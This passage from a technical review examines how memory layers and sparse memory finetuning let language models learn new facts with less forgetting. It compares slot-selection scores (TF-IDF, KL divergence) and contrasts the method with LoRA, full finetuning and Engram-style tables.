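Pouransari and colleagues attribute the gains to the protection of rare facts, since a deep block trains only on related text. The main rival explanation is that the memory bank adds capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 410 million parameters can hold 100 to 200 megabytes, and a memory bank with 12.7 billion parameters can hold 3 to 6 gigabytes.

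The plain 410-million-parameter model may well have reached its capacity, like the small models in which Marek and colleagues found a trade-off between learning and forgetting. It had trained on about 2,700 tokens per parameter, and then on twice as many, whereas compute-optimal training uses 7 to 20. One of the small models, with six million parameters, had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter. Reaching capacity would explain why doubling the training gained almost nothing, but so would the cycle of learning and forgetting, in which the gain levels off at $gr/(1-r)$ however often the fact returns.

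The design makes the two explanations hard to separate. If all blocks are at level $l$ and each has $s$ parameters, the bank has $16^l s$ parameters. If block size is fixed, moving one level deeper makes updates rarer but also makes the bank 16 times larger. If bank size is fixed, moving one level deeper makes each fetched block a sixteenth as large. In the experiments, deeper levels did better when block size was fixed, and shallower levels did better when bank size was fixed. Training length also varied, with the fourth level trained on 32 times as many tokens as the first.

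The number of parameters in use also mattered more than how rarely they trained in comparisons with a fixed bank of 4.6 billion parameters and the frozen 160-million-parameter anchor. A design that fetched only 1.1 million parameters, from levels 2 to 4, scored 37.8% on the knowledge benchmarks, against 34.1% without memory. That is a large gain for less than 1% more parameters in use. But the best score, 43.2%, came from fetching 289 million parameters from first-level blocks alone, which train most often.

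The appendices don't settle the question. One describes the deep blocks as shielded from forgetting, but its measurements show only that knowledge scores rise with longer training, which would also happen if the bank still had unused room. Another shows that the fetched blocks' lead over the generic block grows during training, and attributes this to the bank's far larger number of parameters. Chang and colleagues followed facts after their last appearance, but none of these experiments did. Running that test on a plain model and on one with memory blocks would show whether the blocks raise $r$.

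Capacity can't be the full explanation, though. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) treats capacity and interference as separate limits, and cites results for MEMIT, a method that calculates changes to a model's weights to insert facts. In the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, MEMIT could insert 10,000 facts in a single batch, but when it inserted facts one after another, catastrophic forgetting set in after about 1,400 edits. The number of weights was the same in both cases, so the damage came from making the updates one after another. A plain model with 1.4 billion parameters also scored higher on the knowledge benchmarks than the 410-million-parameter model with its bank of 12.7 billion parameters (49.7% against 45.9%), although some of those benchmarks test more than stored facts.

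### Comparisons with memory layers and Engram

Earlier results with memory layers leave the same doubt. Berges and colleagues pretrained models on a trillion tokens and compared memory layers with other designs that had roughly the same total number of parameters. In the F1 scores on TriviaQA below, the first column gives the size of the dense model, and the three other designs add between 0.8 and 2.3 billion parameters to it:

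| Base model | Dense | MoE | PEER | Memory layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134 million | 7.7 | 13.1 | 16.3 | 18.8 |
| 373 million | 17.7 | 19.9 | 26.4 | 28.1 |
| 720 million | 24.9 | 28.1 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.6 | 31.5 | 42.5 | 42.9 |

The number of parameters alone doesn't explain the scores, because the MoE was far behind the other two sparse designs, as it was on NaturalQuestions. The advantage of small units fits the protection explanation, but small units also let the model match information to each token more precisely. The MoE may also have scored lower because each expert selected its tokens in training, while each token selected its expert in testing.

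Larger tables raised the score of the 1.3-billion-parameter model further, from 42.9 with a million slots to 62.1 with 64 million. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* counts this as evidence for capacity. But each slot in the 64-million-slot table is also read 64 times less often on average, so the slots could be better protected too.

In one experiment, Berges and colleagues kept the table at about a billion parameters and changed the size of the slots. A million slots of 1,024 numbers gave the best predictions of TriviaQA answers, with a negative log-likelihood of 8.34, compared with 8.75 for 16 million slots of 64 numbers. Spreading the same parameters over more and smaller slots, each read more rarely, made recall worse. However, a token that reads the same number of smaller slots also gets less information, which may have outweighed any protection from rarer reads.

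The timing of the gains doesn't clearly support the protection explanation either. With 64 billion memory parameters, an 8-billion-parameter model led its dense counterpart on TriviaQA by 5.9 points after 200 billion tokens and by 4.5 points after a trillion. Its lead on MMLU shrank from 8.8 points to 3.4, while its lead on NaturalQuestions grew from 0.8 to 1.8. Protection should matter more as training goes on, because the model has more facts to forget. A lead that is largest early suggests that the model learned facts faster, which corresponds to a higher $g$. Berges and colleagues did not measure forgetting, and mention less forgetting only as a hope for future learning methods.

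Engram allows a cleaner comparison, because Cheng and colleagues gave two models the same number of parameters, 26.7 billion, and the same number in use for each token. One was an MoE with 72 routed experts per layer. The other had 17 fewer experts per layer and used the freed 5.7 billion parameters for Engram tables, whose rows are each active far more rarely than an expert. After training on the same 262 billion tokens, the model with tables scored 50.7% on TriviaQA, against 48.8% for the pure MoE. On PopQA, it scored 19.4%, against 19.2%.

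A dense model with 4.1 billion parameters and the same amount of computation scored 33.0% on TriviaQA and 15.1% on PopQA. Most of the improvement over the dense model therefore came with moving to a large sparse model of either kind, and the table's much rarer activation added little. When Cheng and colleagues enlarged the tables to 18.5 billion parameters, the PopQA score rose to 21.2%, a bigger gain than exchanging experts for tables had brought.

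Switching off the tables in the 26.7-billion-parameter model showed that pretraining had moved much of the model's factual knowledge into them. But the model had only slightly more factual knowledge than an MoE of the same size.

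## Why does a memory layer still forget if every slot it reads is trained?

One token reads only 0.012% of the slots in a large memory layer, but a training step adds up the gradients of thousands of tokens, and nearly every text reads some of the same slots. Lin and colleagues found that ordinary finetuning of a model with a memory layer still causes catastrophic forgetting. Forgetting was worst when every parameter in the model could change. The negative log-likelihood on GSM8K reached 3.87 in that case, but stayed below 1.5 when they trained only selected slots. Even with the rest of the model frozen, training the values of all the slots a batch had read erased more old knowledge than training a selected few. The selective version lost only 11% of its NaturalQuestions score.

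### How much of the table one batch reads

With 64 sequences of 64 tokens, a batch of trivia facts makes up to $R$ = 524,288 reads, half the number of slots, $N$ = 1,048,576. If each read hit a random slot, the share of slots with at least one read would be

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{R} \approx 1-e^{-R/N} = 1-e^{-0.5} \approx 39\%$$

or about 413,000 slots. Lin and colleagues also trained on paragraphs from Wikipedia, in batches of 64 sequences of 512 tokens. The same formula gives 98% for those.

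Real batches read fewer slots. All 64 sequences in a trivia batch were paraphrases of one fact, so their tokens selected many of the same slots. Most paraphrases were also shorter than 64 tokens, and the researchers ignored reads from the padding (empty tokens) that filled the remaining positions. They estimated that a batch usually reads 1,000 to 100,000 slots, which is at most about 10% of the table.

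Even so, the updates add up over a run. After a thousand steps, each slot has been updated 95 times on average if every step changes 100,000 slots, and 0.5 times if every step changes 500.

A batch reads a larger share of the slots in a smaller table. In the model of Gupta and colleagues, each token reads 64 of a layer's 16,384 slots, and a batch has 16 sequences. If a medical exam question with its answer takes about 100 tokens, a batch makes 102,400 reads, more than six per slot. Random reads would then reach 99.8% of the table, so a training step that updated every slot it read would hardly be sparse.

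### Slots that almost every text reads

Reads also concentrate on some slots. Lample and colleagues ran their million-slot memory on 5,000 news articles and compared the actual reading weights with a perfectly even spread. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ, was 0.95. Reading only 405,000 of the slots evenly would give the same value ($N e^{-0.95}$). At this divergence, two reads drawn at random in proportion to their weight would hit the same slot at least 2.6 times as often as under even reading.

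An overall figure like this can hide a small group of slots that the model reads far more often, such as the general-purpose ones that Lin and colleagues suspect. Training one of these slots does more harm because the model reads it for almost every old text. The slot can also move further in a single step because so many tokens in the batch add to its gradient.

### The selection algorithm

The remedy is to train only the slots that the new text reads much more than text in general does. Search engines face a similar problem when they look for the words that characterise a document. "The" is frequent in every document, so its frequency says little about any one of them. A standard solution is TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), which multiplies a word's share of the document by a factor that shrinks as more documents contain the word. Lin and colleagues apply it with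 slots as words and batches as documents:

1. Before finetuning, run the model on a background corpus, here 1,000 random batches from DCLM, a large collection of web text for pretraining. For each slot, count the batches that read it at least once. These counts stay fixed from then on.
2. For each new batch, count how often its tokens read each slot.
3. Score each slot with the formula below.
4. Take the $t$ slots with the highest scores.
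5. Let the gradient change only the values of those $t$ slots, and keep everything else in the model frozen for this step.

With $c(i)$ for the number of times the current batch reads slot $i$, $|B|$ for the number of background batches and $n_i$ for the number of those that read the slot, the score is

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

Suppose a batch makes 524,288 reads. A general slot receives 2,000 of them and appears in 900 of the 1,000 background batches. A slot specific to the new fact receives 500 and appears in 3. Their scores are

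$$\frac{2{,}000}{524{,}288}\cdot\ln\frac{1{,}001}{901} \approx 0.0004 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{500}{524{,}288}\cdot\ln\frac{1{,}001}{4} \approx 0.0053$$

The general slot has four times as many reads, but the specific slot scores 13 times as high. The general slot would need about 26,000 reads to match that score, and a batch of 4,096 tokens with four heads can read any one slot at most 16,384 times. A slot that appears in every background batch scores zero however often it is read.

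Step 5 does not change what the model reads. All 128 slots per token still contribute to the output, including the ones that do not train. To get this effect, the researchers replace the table of values $V$ in the forward pass with

$$V' = M\odot V + \operatorname{sg}(V) - \operatorname{sg}(M\odot V)$$

Here $M$ is 1 for the selected slots and 0 for the others, and $\operatorname{sg}$ (stop-gradient) means a quantity is treated as a constant when computing gradients. The first and third terms cancel, so $V'$ has the same values as $V$. The gradient flows only through the first term, so it is zero for unselected slots.

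The algorithm scores each batch separately, so it needs no boundaries between tasks, but the scores depend on what the batch contains. If the 64 sequences stated 64 different facts, the specific slot in the example would get about 8 reads instead of 500, and its score would fall to 0.00008. The general slot would still get 2,000 reads, because all the sequences read it, and would score five times as high as the specific one. Lin and colleagues mention selecting slots for each sequence separately as a possible refinement.

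### Which parts of the algorithm matter

Lin and colleagues compared several ways to choose which slots to train while the model learned 1,000 trivia facts. Training only 500 slots selected by TF-IDF, or 0.05% of the table, taught the model about as much as training every slot the batch had read, and the model kept more of its old knowledge. They used 10,000 slots, or 1%, for the Wikipedia paragraphs, which contain more information per batch.

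Selecting the most-read slots without TF-IDF's background factor worked worse. With 500 or more slots, the model learned the new facts about as well as with TF-IDF but forgot more. With only 50 slots, the gap widened, and the model also learned less. This is expected, because general slots take up much of a short list of the most-read slots. The ranking matters less as the selection grows, because both rules eventually select every slot.

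The choice of background corpus also affects forgetting. When the researchers counted background reads on the TriviaQA facts themselves, the model learned slightly less and forgot considerably more. That background lowers the scores of slots that many trivia facts share, but it doesn't protect slots that matter for other kinds of text. Counting on NaturalQuestions, which was also the forgetting test, gave about the same results as counting on general web text. Developers therefore don't seem to need to know in advance which test will measure forgetting, at least when it asks general factual questions.

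The score gives almost no protection to slots that store a single rare fact. A slot read by one of 1,000 background batches has a background factor of $\ln(1{,}001/2)$, or 6.2, compared with 6.9 for a slot that none of them read. Such a slot is protected mainly because few new batches read it. Lin and colleagues make a related point about NaturalQuestions. Their ranking spares the slots that many of the questions use, but fully preserving the answers might require more weight for slots that any question uses. The background counts are also fixed and include nothing from the finetuning itself, so a slot that stored the first new fact scores no lower when the thousandth arrives.

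In *A Parametric Memory Head for Continual Generative Retrieval*, Mekonnen, Tang and de Rijke (2026) use a background that does grow, a log of which slots earlier queries used. Their score is otherwise nearly the same as TF-IDF. Their model answers a search query by generating the identifier of a document, so it has to learn new identifiers whenever documents arrive. They trained it on half of a collection of about 320,000 web documents, then on five further batches of 10% each. After each round of ordinary finetuning, they froze the model and trained 10,000 of the 160,000 slots in a memory attached to its output. They also froze the most-used slots, whatever their score.

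They measured how far the search quality for earlier documents had fallen by the end since the model learned them. The measure of quality gives a query 100 points if the right document comes first, 50 if it comes second, and so on down to tenth place. In the setting of the table, the fall was 55.7 points before the memory training. Afterwards, with 10,000 trained slots, it depended on how many slots were frozen:

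| Most-used slots frozen | Fall on earlier documents | Quality on new documents, just after learning them | Average over all documents at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 26.3 | 62.4 | 29.8 |
| 10% | 22.6 | 61.9 | 31.5 |
| 30% | 20.9 | 59.3 | 30.8 |
| 50% | 21.9 | 55.0 | 28.5 |

Freezing a tenth of the slots reduced forgetting by 3.7 points more than the score did, with little loss of new learning. Freezing half reduced new learning by more than it reduced forgetting. With 10% frozen, training 50,000 slots instead of 10,000 reduced forgetting by only 0.3 points, similar to the levelling off that Lin and colleagues saw. The comparison is limited as evidence about interference between slots because most of the damage came from the ordinary finetuning beforehand, and the memory repaired part of it despite training only on new queries. Mekonnen and colleagues describe this repair as recalibrating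 the output, but do not measure how it works.

### A rival score based on KL divergence

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* proposes to replace TF-IDF with a score from the KL divergence. Let $p_i = c(i)/\sum_j c(j)$ be the share of the batch's reads that go to slot $i$, and $b_i$ its share in the background. The score is the slot's contribution to the divergence between the two distributions:

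$$s_{\text{KL}}(i) = p_i\,\log\frac{p_i+\varepsilon}{b_i+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A slot scores highly if the batch reads it a lot and much more than the background does. If it gets a smaller share than in the background, its score is negative.

In this version, the background share came from up to 200 texts and counted only whether each text read the slot, as TF-IDF does. Setting $\varepsilon$ aside, one can then write the new score in terms of the old one:

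$$s_{\text{KL}}(i) = s_{\text{TF-IDF}}(i) + p_i\log(D\,p_i)$$

Here $D$ is roughly the number of different slots that an average background text reads. The extra term raises the score of slots with many reads in the current batch, whether or not they are general slots. Doubling a slot's reads doubles its TF-IDF score but more than doubles its KL score.

The bonus can undo the purpose of the background. The batch share counts every read, while the background counts at most one read per text, so a slot that every text reads thousands of times looks far rarer in the background than it is. The same four researchers, Gupta and colleagues, fixed this by counting every read in the background too. The table applies each rule to the two slots from the earlier example. It assumes that background batches are as large as the current one and read 100,000 different slots on average. It also assumes that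 the general slot has the same share of reads in the background as in the batch, and that the specific slot got 100 reads in each of its three background batches.

| Rule | General slot | Specific slot | Rule prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reads | 2,000 | 500 | general |
| TF-IDF | 0.0004 | 0.0053 | specific |
| KL, background counts texts | 0.023 | 0.0096 | general |
| KL, background counts reads | 0 | 0.0071 | specific |

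The corrected rule performed much like TF-IDF in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on medical exam questions and measured forgetting by perplexity on Wikipedia text (WikiText) and accuracy on TriviaQA. They tested memory layers added beside the existing FFNs, the same setup with a trainable scaling factor, and memory layers in place of the FFNs.

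| Design | Rule | Medical exam accuracy | WikiText perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 34.4% | 13.15 | 25.6% |
| Memory added | KL | 36.9% | 12.72 | 25.2% |
| Memory added | TF-IDF | 34.6% | 12.77 | 25.5% |
| Memory added, trainable scale | KL | 37.8% | 13.14 | 22.3% |
| Memory added, trainable scale | TF-IDF | 36.9% | 13.46 | 24.5% |
| Memory replaces FFN | KL | 35.4% | 16.58 | 17.9% |
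| Memory replaces FFN | TF-IDF | 35.5% | 16.50 | 20.7% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that KL protects general language modelling better and TF-IDF protects facts better. Their results support the claim about facts more strongly. TF-IDF kept more TriviaQA accuracy in all three designs, but KL had the lower perplexity in only two, and one of those differences was tiny. In the plain added design, the model also learned almost nothing with TF-IDF, so there was little new learning to cause forgetting. Repeated runs of one setup differed by up to about 1.8 points on TriviaQA, nearly as much as the gap between the rules.

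They suggest that KL keeps selecting the same heavily read slots and that repeated updates damage the facts stored there. The formula favours such slots, but they did not report which slots each rule selected. In the earlier experiments with the uncorrected rule, KL forgot slightly more than TF-IDF when the model learned trivia and was steadier when it learned from documents. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* explains this by a "KL constraint" that keeps the model close to the background distribution, but the score only decides which slots train, and nothing in the method limits how far they move.

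### Core sets, and where a fact is stored

Training happens before anyone asks a question about the new fact, so the selection has to find the slots that the question will read without seeing it. To check whether it does, Lin and colleagues compared the selected slots with the fact's core set, their name for the 100 to 500 slots that its question and all its paraphrases share. For three facts, they report the size of the core set and the number of slots that had to train before the model could answer:

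| Fact | Core set | Slots needed |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin's four-year ban over a drugs test | 477 | 25 |
| Vienna, the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* | 169 | 25 |
| Walter Hagen, first US-born winner of golf's British Open | 193 | 100 |

A small part of the core set is enough because the layer's output is a weighted sum of slot values. If training changes the selected values by $\Delta V_i$, the output for the question changes by $\sum_i s_i\,\Delta V_i$, where $s_i$ is the weight on slot $i$ and the sum covers the selected slots read for the question. Any group of these slots with enough total weight can supply the required change, and a smaller group can supply it if each value moves further. The smallest selection in the wider tests was also 25 slots, so two of these facts might have needed even fewer.

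Lin and colleagues found that the 100 slots TF-IDF selected matched the core set fairly well, and that both were often concentrated at the ends of names. They judged this by eye from a few examples and did not report how many slots the two sets share. The core set may also include many general slots. The sentences about a fact all contain common words and end with the same end-of-text marker, so slots that every English sentence reads would be in every core set. Comparing sentences about unrelated facts would show how many of these slots there are. If they make up a large share of the core set, that would also help explain why so few of the 477 slots for the swimmer's ban had to train.

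An Engram table has no learned keys, so it has no core set. *User as Engram* (2026), which describes how to write facts about individual users into such a table, points out that a fact written once carries over to a paraphrase only if the paraphrase ends in the same tokens. Its remedy is to write the fact under every expected wording.

A core set shows where one question can pick up a newly trained fact, but not everywhere the model stores it. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that ordinary language models can retrieve the same fact through several subsets of their layers, and that no single layer is enough. In Lin and colleagues' model, eleven frozen layers process the name "Michelle Smith-de Bruin" before the memory layer looks anything up, and ten more turn the result into words.

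Whether a fact seems forgotten may also depend on the task. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that a model relies on different parameters for the same fact in different tasks. Lin and colleagues tested facts only with quiz questions. A task that uses the swimmer's ban as one step in a longer argument might read few of the slots that the quiz question reads, so the model could fail to use a fact it can recite.

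## How much less does a model forget when only selected memory slots are trained?

In the study that introduced sparse memory finetuning, the model lost 11% of its NaturalQuestions score with that method, compared with 71% with LoRA and 89% with full finetuning. A later study found a smaller gap, and the sparse method also learned less in that study. Part of the sparse method's advantage there may come from changing the model less, which any method can do with a lower learning rate.

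### A thousand facts in sequence

Lin and colleagues first used the task described earlier, in which a model learns 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, with one training step per fact on a batch of its paraphrases. This setting is hard because nothing else in the batch counteracts the side effects of the step. They chose it because a user's preference or correction also reaches a model as one short text.

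The experiment compared two models of about 1.3 billion parameters, pretrained on the same data. The dense model was trained with full finetuning and, separately, with LoRA. The other model had a memory layer, and sparse memory finetuning updated only 500 of its slots at each step. Each method ran with its best settings. These included AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, for the dense model, while plain gradient steps worked best for the memory slots. Sparse memory finetuning still forgot less when all three methods used AdamW.

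All three methods reached an F1 above 0.7 on the new facts, according to an appendix. The dense model's score on NaturalQuestions fell from about 0.14 to about 0.015 with full finetuning and about 0.04 with LoRA. The memory model's final score was below 0.15. If that score and the 11% drop come from the same run, the memory model began below 0.17 and lost less than 0.02, compared with about 0.12 for full finetuning and 0.10 for LoRA.

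The memory model started ahead because it had retained more knowledge from pretraining. Berges and colleagues had found a lead of about ten points on TriviaQA for models of this size. If the lead was similar here, the dense model had to gain about ten points more to reach the same final score, and learning more usually causes more forgetting.

Different starting weights can't explain the whole gap, because the memory model also forgot heavily when Lin and colleagues fully finetuned it from the same weights as the sparse version. They did not report LoRA on the memory model, so the comparison with LoRA lacks this control.

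### Learning from documents

The second task used 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and the Wikipedia pages that contain the answers. Lin and colleagues split the pages into 1,824 chunks of about a paragraph each. A language model wrote many versions of each chunk, and 64 of these made up one batch. As before, the model being trained took a step on each chunk before moving on to the next. This time 10,000 slots could change at each step.

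Full finetuning and LoRA learned much better here than on the single facts, probably because the texts were more varied and closer to ordinary pretraining data. Their best versions matched sparse memory finetuning on the 100 questions but still forgot more on the other tests. Lin and colleagues show these results only as curves, and each question is worth one percentage point, so small differences in learning would not be visible.

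### Why methods must be compared at equal learning

Any method can forget less by learning less, and with a learning rate of zero it forgets nothing. A low forgetting score is therefore weak evidence for a method unless the method also learned as much as those it is compared with.

Lin and colleagues' runs with plain gradient steps show how much this matters. The table pairs LoRA and full finetuning runs that learned about the same amount. Before training, the dense model scored about 0.36 on the facts and 0.14 on NaturalQuestions, with a negative log-likelihood of about 1.5 on GSM8K.

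| Method | Learning rate | F1 on the new facts | F1 on NaturalQuestions | Negative log-likelihood on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Full finetuning | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| Full finetuning | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |

Most of LoRA's apparent advantage over full finetuning at equal learning rates came from learning less. At a learning rate of 0.02, LoRA kept a NaturalQuestions score of 0.11, against 0.05 for full finetuning, but it also learned much less. When full finetuning used a tenth of that rate, it learned and forgot the same amount as LoRA. When both methods learned more, LoRA kept more of its NaturalQuestions score, while full finetuning did slightly better on GSM8K.

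*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared LoRA with full finetuning on Llama 2 7B by plotting forgetting against learning after different lengths of training. LoRA usually learned less and forgot less. When trained on programming instructions, LoRA with a rank of 256 matched full finetuning's score on new programming problems and forgot less, but full finetuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting on maths instructions.

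Few studies control for such differences. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, reviewed 64 papers that proposed methods similar to LoRA. Only 25 clearly established comparable conditions, nine repeated the training runs of both methods, and seven chose the learning rate for each method on separate validation data. When Li and colleagues tuned six such methods separately, the methods often scored similarly on the new tasks, but some forgot more than others.

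### What the sweep adds

Lin and colleagues also varied the settings of all three methods and plotted each run's score on the trivia facts against its score on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. They tried four learning rates for full finetuning. For LoRA, they varied the rank, the learning rate, the factor that scales the added matrices, and which weight matrices these were added to. For sparse memory, they tried six slot counts from 25 to 1,000 and two learning rates.

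For most methods, settings that increased learning also increased forgetting, up to a point where stronger updates damaged both scores. Sparse memory finetuning learned more and forgot less than the other two methods. This makes the 11% figure much more convincing, because the result doesn't depend on an unlucky choice of settings for LoRA.

The evidence on full finetuning is weaker. Lin and colleagues left out runs in which learning failed, and they write that learning rates above 0.000005 broke the fully finetuned model. Two of the four rates were higher than that, so at most two runs represent full finetuning. The sweep also measures forgetting on only one test, and it doesn't remove the memory model's head start.

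None of the three studies of sparse memory finetuning compared it with the method in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), which adds a penalty to LoRA for moving away from the original model. Varying the strength of that penalty gave a generally better trade-off between learning and forgetting than the other methods tested in that paper.

### Fitting memory layers into an existing model

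Most developers don't have a model that was pretrained with a memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, from the University of Michigan, tests whether one can be added after pretraining. The researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, and replaced the FFNs in three layers with new memory layers.

Removing the FFNs damaged the model, so the researchers first tried to restore it by training only the memory on general conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset. They then taught the model new facts with either full finetuning or sparse updates.

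Their curves show sparse memory finetuning reaching strong F1 scores on TriviaQA and SimpleQA within a few hundred steps. Full finetuning improved little in that time, while its loss on GSM8K rose. The researchers, who report no learning rates, suggest that a dense model needs more data or more steps. But in Lin and colleagues' experiments, full finetuning learned the trivia facts well once it had a suitable learning rate and optimiser, so the weaker baseline here was probably trained with poor settings.

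The study also has no LoRA run and reports no numerical final scores. It describes the experiment inconsistently, giving the task as HellaSwag in one place and TriviaQA in another, and the size of the recovery set as either 20,000 or 10,000 examples. It supports the claim that a small existing model can learn through added memory slots, but provides little evidence about how much forgetting they prevent.

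### Adding memory beside the FFN or replacing it

A month later, Gupta and colleagues ran a more careful comparison on the same model, with memory layers at layers 6, 12 and 18. The memory either replaced the FFN or worked beside it. In the second case, the layer added a scaled memory output to the FFN's:

$$\text{output} = \operatorname{FFN}(h) + \alpha\,\operatorname{mem}(h)$$

Here $h$ is the token's vector and $\alpha$ starts at 0.01, so the memory has little influence at first. In another variant, $\alpha$ could change during finetuning.

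In the first stage of training, all the memory parameters were trained on 50,000 OpenAssistant replies while the rest of the model stayed frozen. In the second stage, the model made three passes through 60,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Each step of this stage updated only 512 slots per layer, or about 1.4 million parameters in all. LoRA updated about 9 million parameters at every step, and full finetuning updated 494 million.

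The table sets the sparse results with the KL rule beside LoRA and full finetuning. All figures are averages over several runs.

| Method | Medical exam accuracy | Gain in points | WikiText perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | | 13.15 | 25.6% | |
| Memory added | 36.9% | 2.5 | 12.72 | 25.2% | 0.4 |
| Memory added, trainable scale | 37.8% | 3.4 | 13.14 | 22.3% | 3.3 |
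| Memory replaces FFN | 35.4% | 1.0 | 16.58 | 17.9% | 7.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 4.6 | 15.47 | 19.3% | 6.3 |
| Full finetuning | 39.8% | 5.4 | 18.91 | 16.3% | 9.3 |

Replacing the FFNs was clearly worse than adding memory. The model gained only one point on the exam, and its perplexity rose by 26%, more than with LoRA. The damage probably came mostly from removing the FFNs, which contained about 39 million pretrained parameters. A short run on 50,000 replies could not fully make up for that loss.

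Gupta and colleagues write that Lin and colleagues also found it too destructive to overwrite pretrained FFNs, but Lin and colleagues' paper reports no such finding. They also replaced an FFN with a memory layer, but they did so before pretraining, so no trained FFN was lost. Adding memory and keeping the FFN is therefore safer for a finished model, while a new model can be trained with memory in place of an FFN. The added memory made the model 10.5% larger, and the replacement made it 2.6% larger.

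### Why the gap is smaller on the medical exam

Added memory lost 0.4 points on TriviaQA, compared with 6.3 for LoRA. But LoRA gained 4.6 points on the exam, and the memory gained only 2.5. If LoRA's loss grew in proportion to its gain, a LoRA run that gained 2.5 points would lose about 3.4 points on TriviaQA. On that assumption, the memory's smaller gain accounts for about half of the difference in forgetting.

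The version with a trainable scale came closer to LoRA's level of learning, with a gain of 3.4 points, and lost 3.3 points on TriviaQA. If LoRA's loss scaled in proportion to its gain, it would lose 4.7 points for the same gain. This 1.4-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs of the sparse version. The advantage in perplexity was clearer, since the sparse version stayed at the original model's level while LoRA's perplexity would have risen to about 14.9.

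The scale is a likely reason for the extra forgetting. It adds only three trainable numbers to the model, but they affect every token. A larger scale strengthens the memory's output for unrelated text, even when that text activates none of the slots trained on the exam.

Nobody has tested whether LoRA's losses are proportional to its gains in this setup. In Lin and colleagues' runs with plain gradient steps, LoRA's first 5 points of F1 on the new facts came with a loss of 3 points on NaturalQuestions, and the next 17 with a loss of only 2 more. If the exam behaved the same way, a weaker LoRA run would have lost more than 3.4 points, and the memory's advantage would be larger than estimated. In other studies, forgetting rose sharply only above a certain learning rate. If that happened here, the advantage would be smaller. Gupta and colleagues used one learning rate and one rank for LoRA, so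 their data can't show which is true, but a sweep like Lin and colleagues' would.

The sparse method may have learned less here because the exam used new questions, whereas Lin and colleagues tested the model on facts it had just trained on. Training a memory slot on one question helps with another only if the model reads that slot for both, so very local updates may be a disadvantage when the goal is to generalise.

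Slots were also updated far more often than in Lin and colleagues' fact experiment. Three passes through 60,000 questions in batches of 16 take 11,250 steps, and each step changed 512 of the 16,384 slots in a layer. The average slot was therefore updated about 350 times, compared with 0.5 times in their experiment. Even if each step changes few slots, training can update the whole table many times over, which removes most of the protection that comes from using each slot rarely.

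The experiment also doesn't show how much of the low forgetting came from the sparse updates. Only the memory models went through the first stage, and Gupta and colleagues don't report their scores after it. Perplexity on WikiText ended below that of the original model, which suggests that some of the training, perhaps the first stage, improved general prediction. An improvement in the first stage could hide a loss during the exam training. Separating the effects of the first stage and the sparse updates would require the scores between the stages and a run that trains every slot in the added memory. Gupta and colleagues list the failure to separate them as a limitation, along with testing only one small model and one subject.

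### Larger models

Two studies from 2026 tested related designs in larger models. Both use tables addressed by word sequences, as in Engram, and train every row looked up for the new text instead of selecting rows with a background score.

Hou and Wang (2026), in *When to Adapt*, added such a memory table to four layers of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and froze the original weights. They trained Qwen3-4B on 1,000 examples of either news classification or medical exam questions. Averaged over tests from other fields, the two resulting models kept 99.4% to 100.1% of their original scores.

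The table should activate only when the text matches word sequences from the training data, but the matching was looser than intended. In the two cases with the most activity, 26% to 28% of tokens from the unrelated field activated the table. The retention came mainly from a learned gate, which shrank the table's contribution to about 0.08% of the length of the token's vector. The small scale in Gupta and colleagues' added memory may protect the model similarly, by keeping the memory's output small on unrelated text. If so, sparse updates alone would explain less of the retention.

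Even with such a small contribution, training on news changed 7.55% of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers to medical questions. Nearly as many answers changed for the better as for the worse, so accuracy fell only from 53.65% to 53.60%.

The largest test is in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, which uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion ordinary parameters and 51 billion in its built-in table. The model learned to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, with 5,000 examples for each. When only the table was trained, the model solved 68 of 128 maths problems afterwards, down from 71, and still solved every programming problem it had solved before. A single LoRA trained on all seven languages in turn cut the maths score to 32, mostly because the model stopped giving its answers in a readable form. Training a fresh LoRA for each language, and merging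 it into the weights before the next, raised the maths score to 94.

The table learned the languages less well than the LoRAs did. For Northern Sami, the model got 13 of 64 test words right after training the table and 31 or 32 after training a LoRA. At the end of the sequence, accuracy over all seven languages was 57% with the table, 66% with the single LoRA and 69% with the merged LoRAs. Between learning each of the first six languages and the end of the sequence, accuracy on that language fell by an average of 7.3 points with the table and 7.0 with the merged LoRAs. But the table forgot a larger share of the words it had got right, 28 of 226, against 27 of 276 for the merged LoRAs.

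This experiment repeats the medical result at a much larger scale. Updating a sparse table did little harm to general abilities, but the model learned less. The result comes from one order of languages and one training run, and the methods differed in how many parameters they trained.

### A memory that rewrites itself while reading

Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, tested sparse memory on a much longer stream of text. Their layer uses the same lookup as a memory layer, but it keeps updating its slots while the model is in use to remember details from the current text, such as a name that appeared thousands of tokens earlier. The ordinary weights stay frozen.

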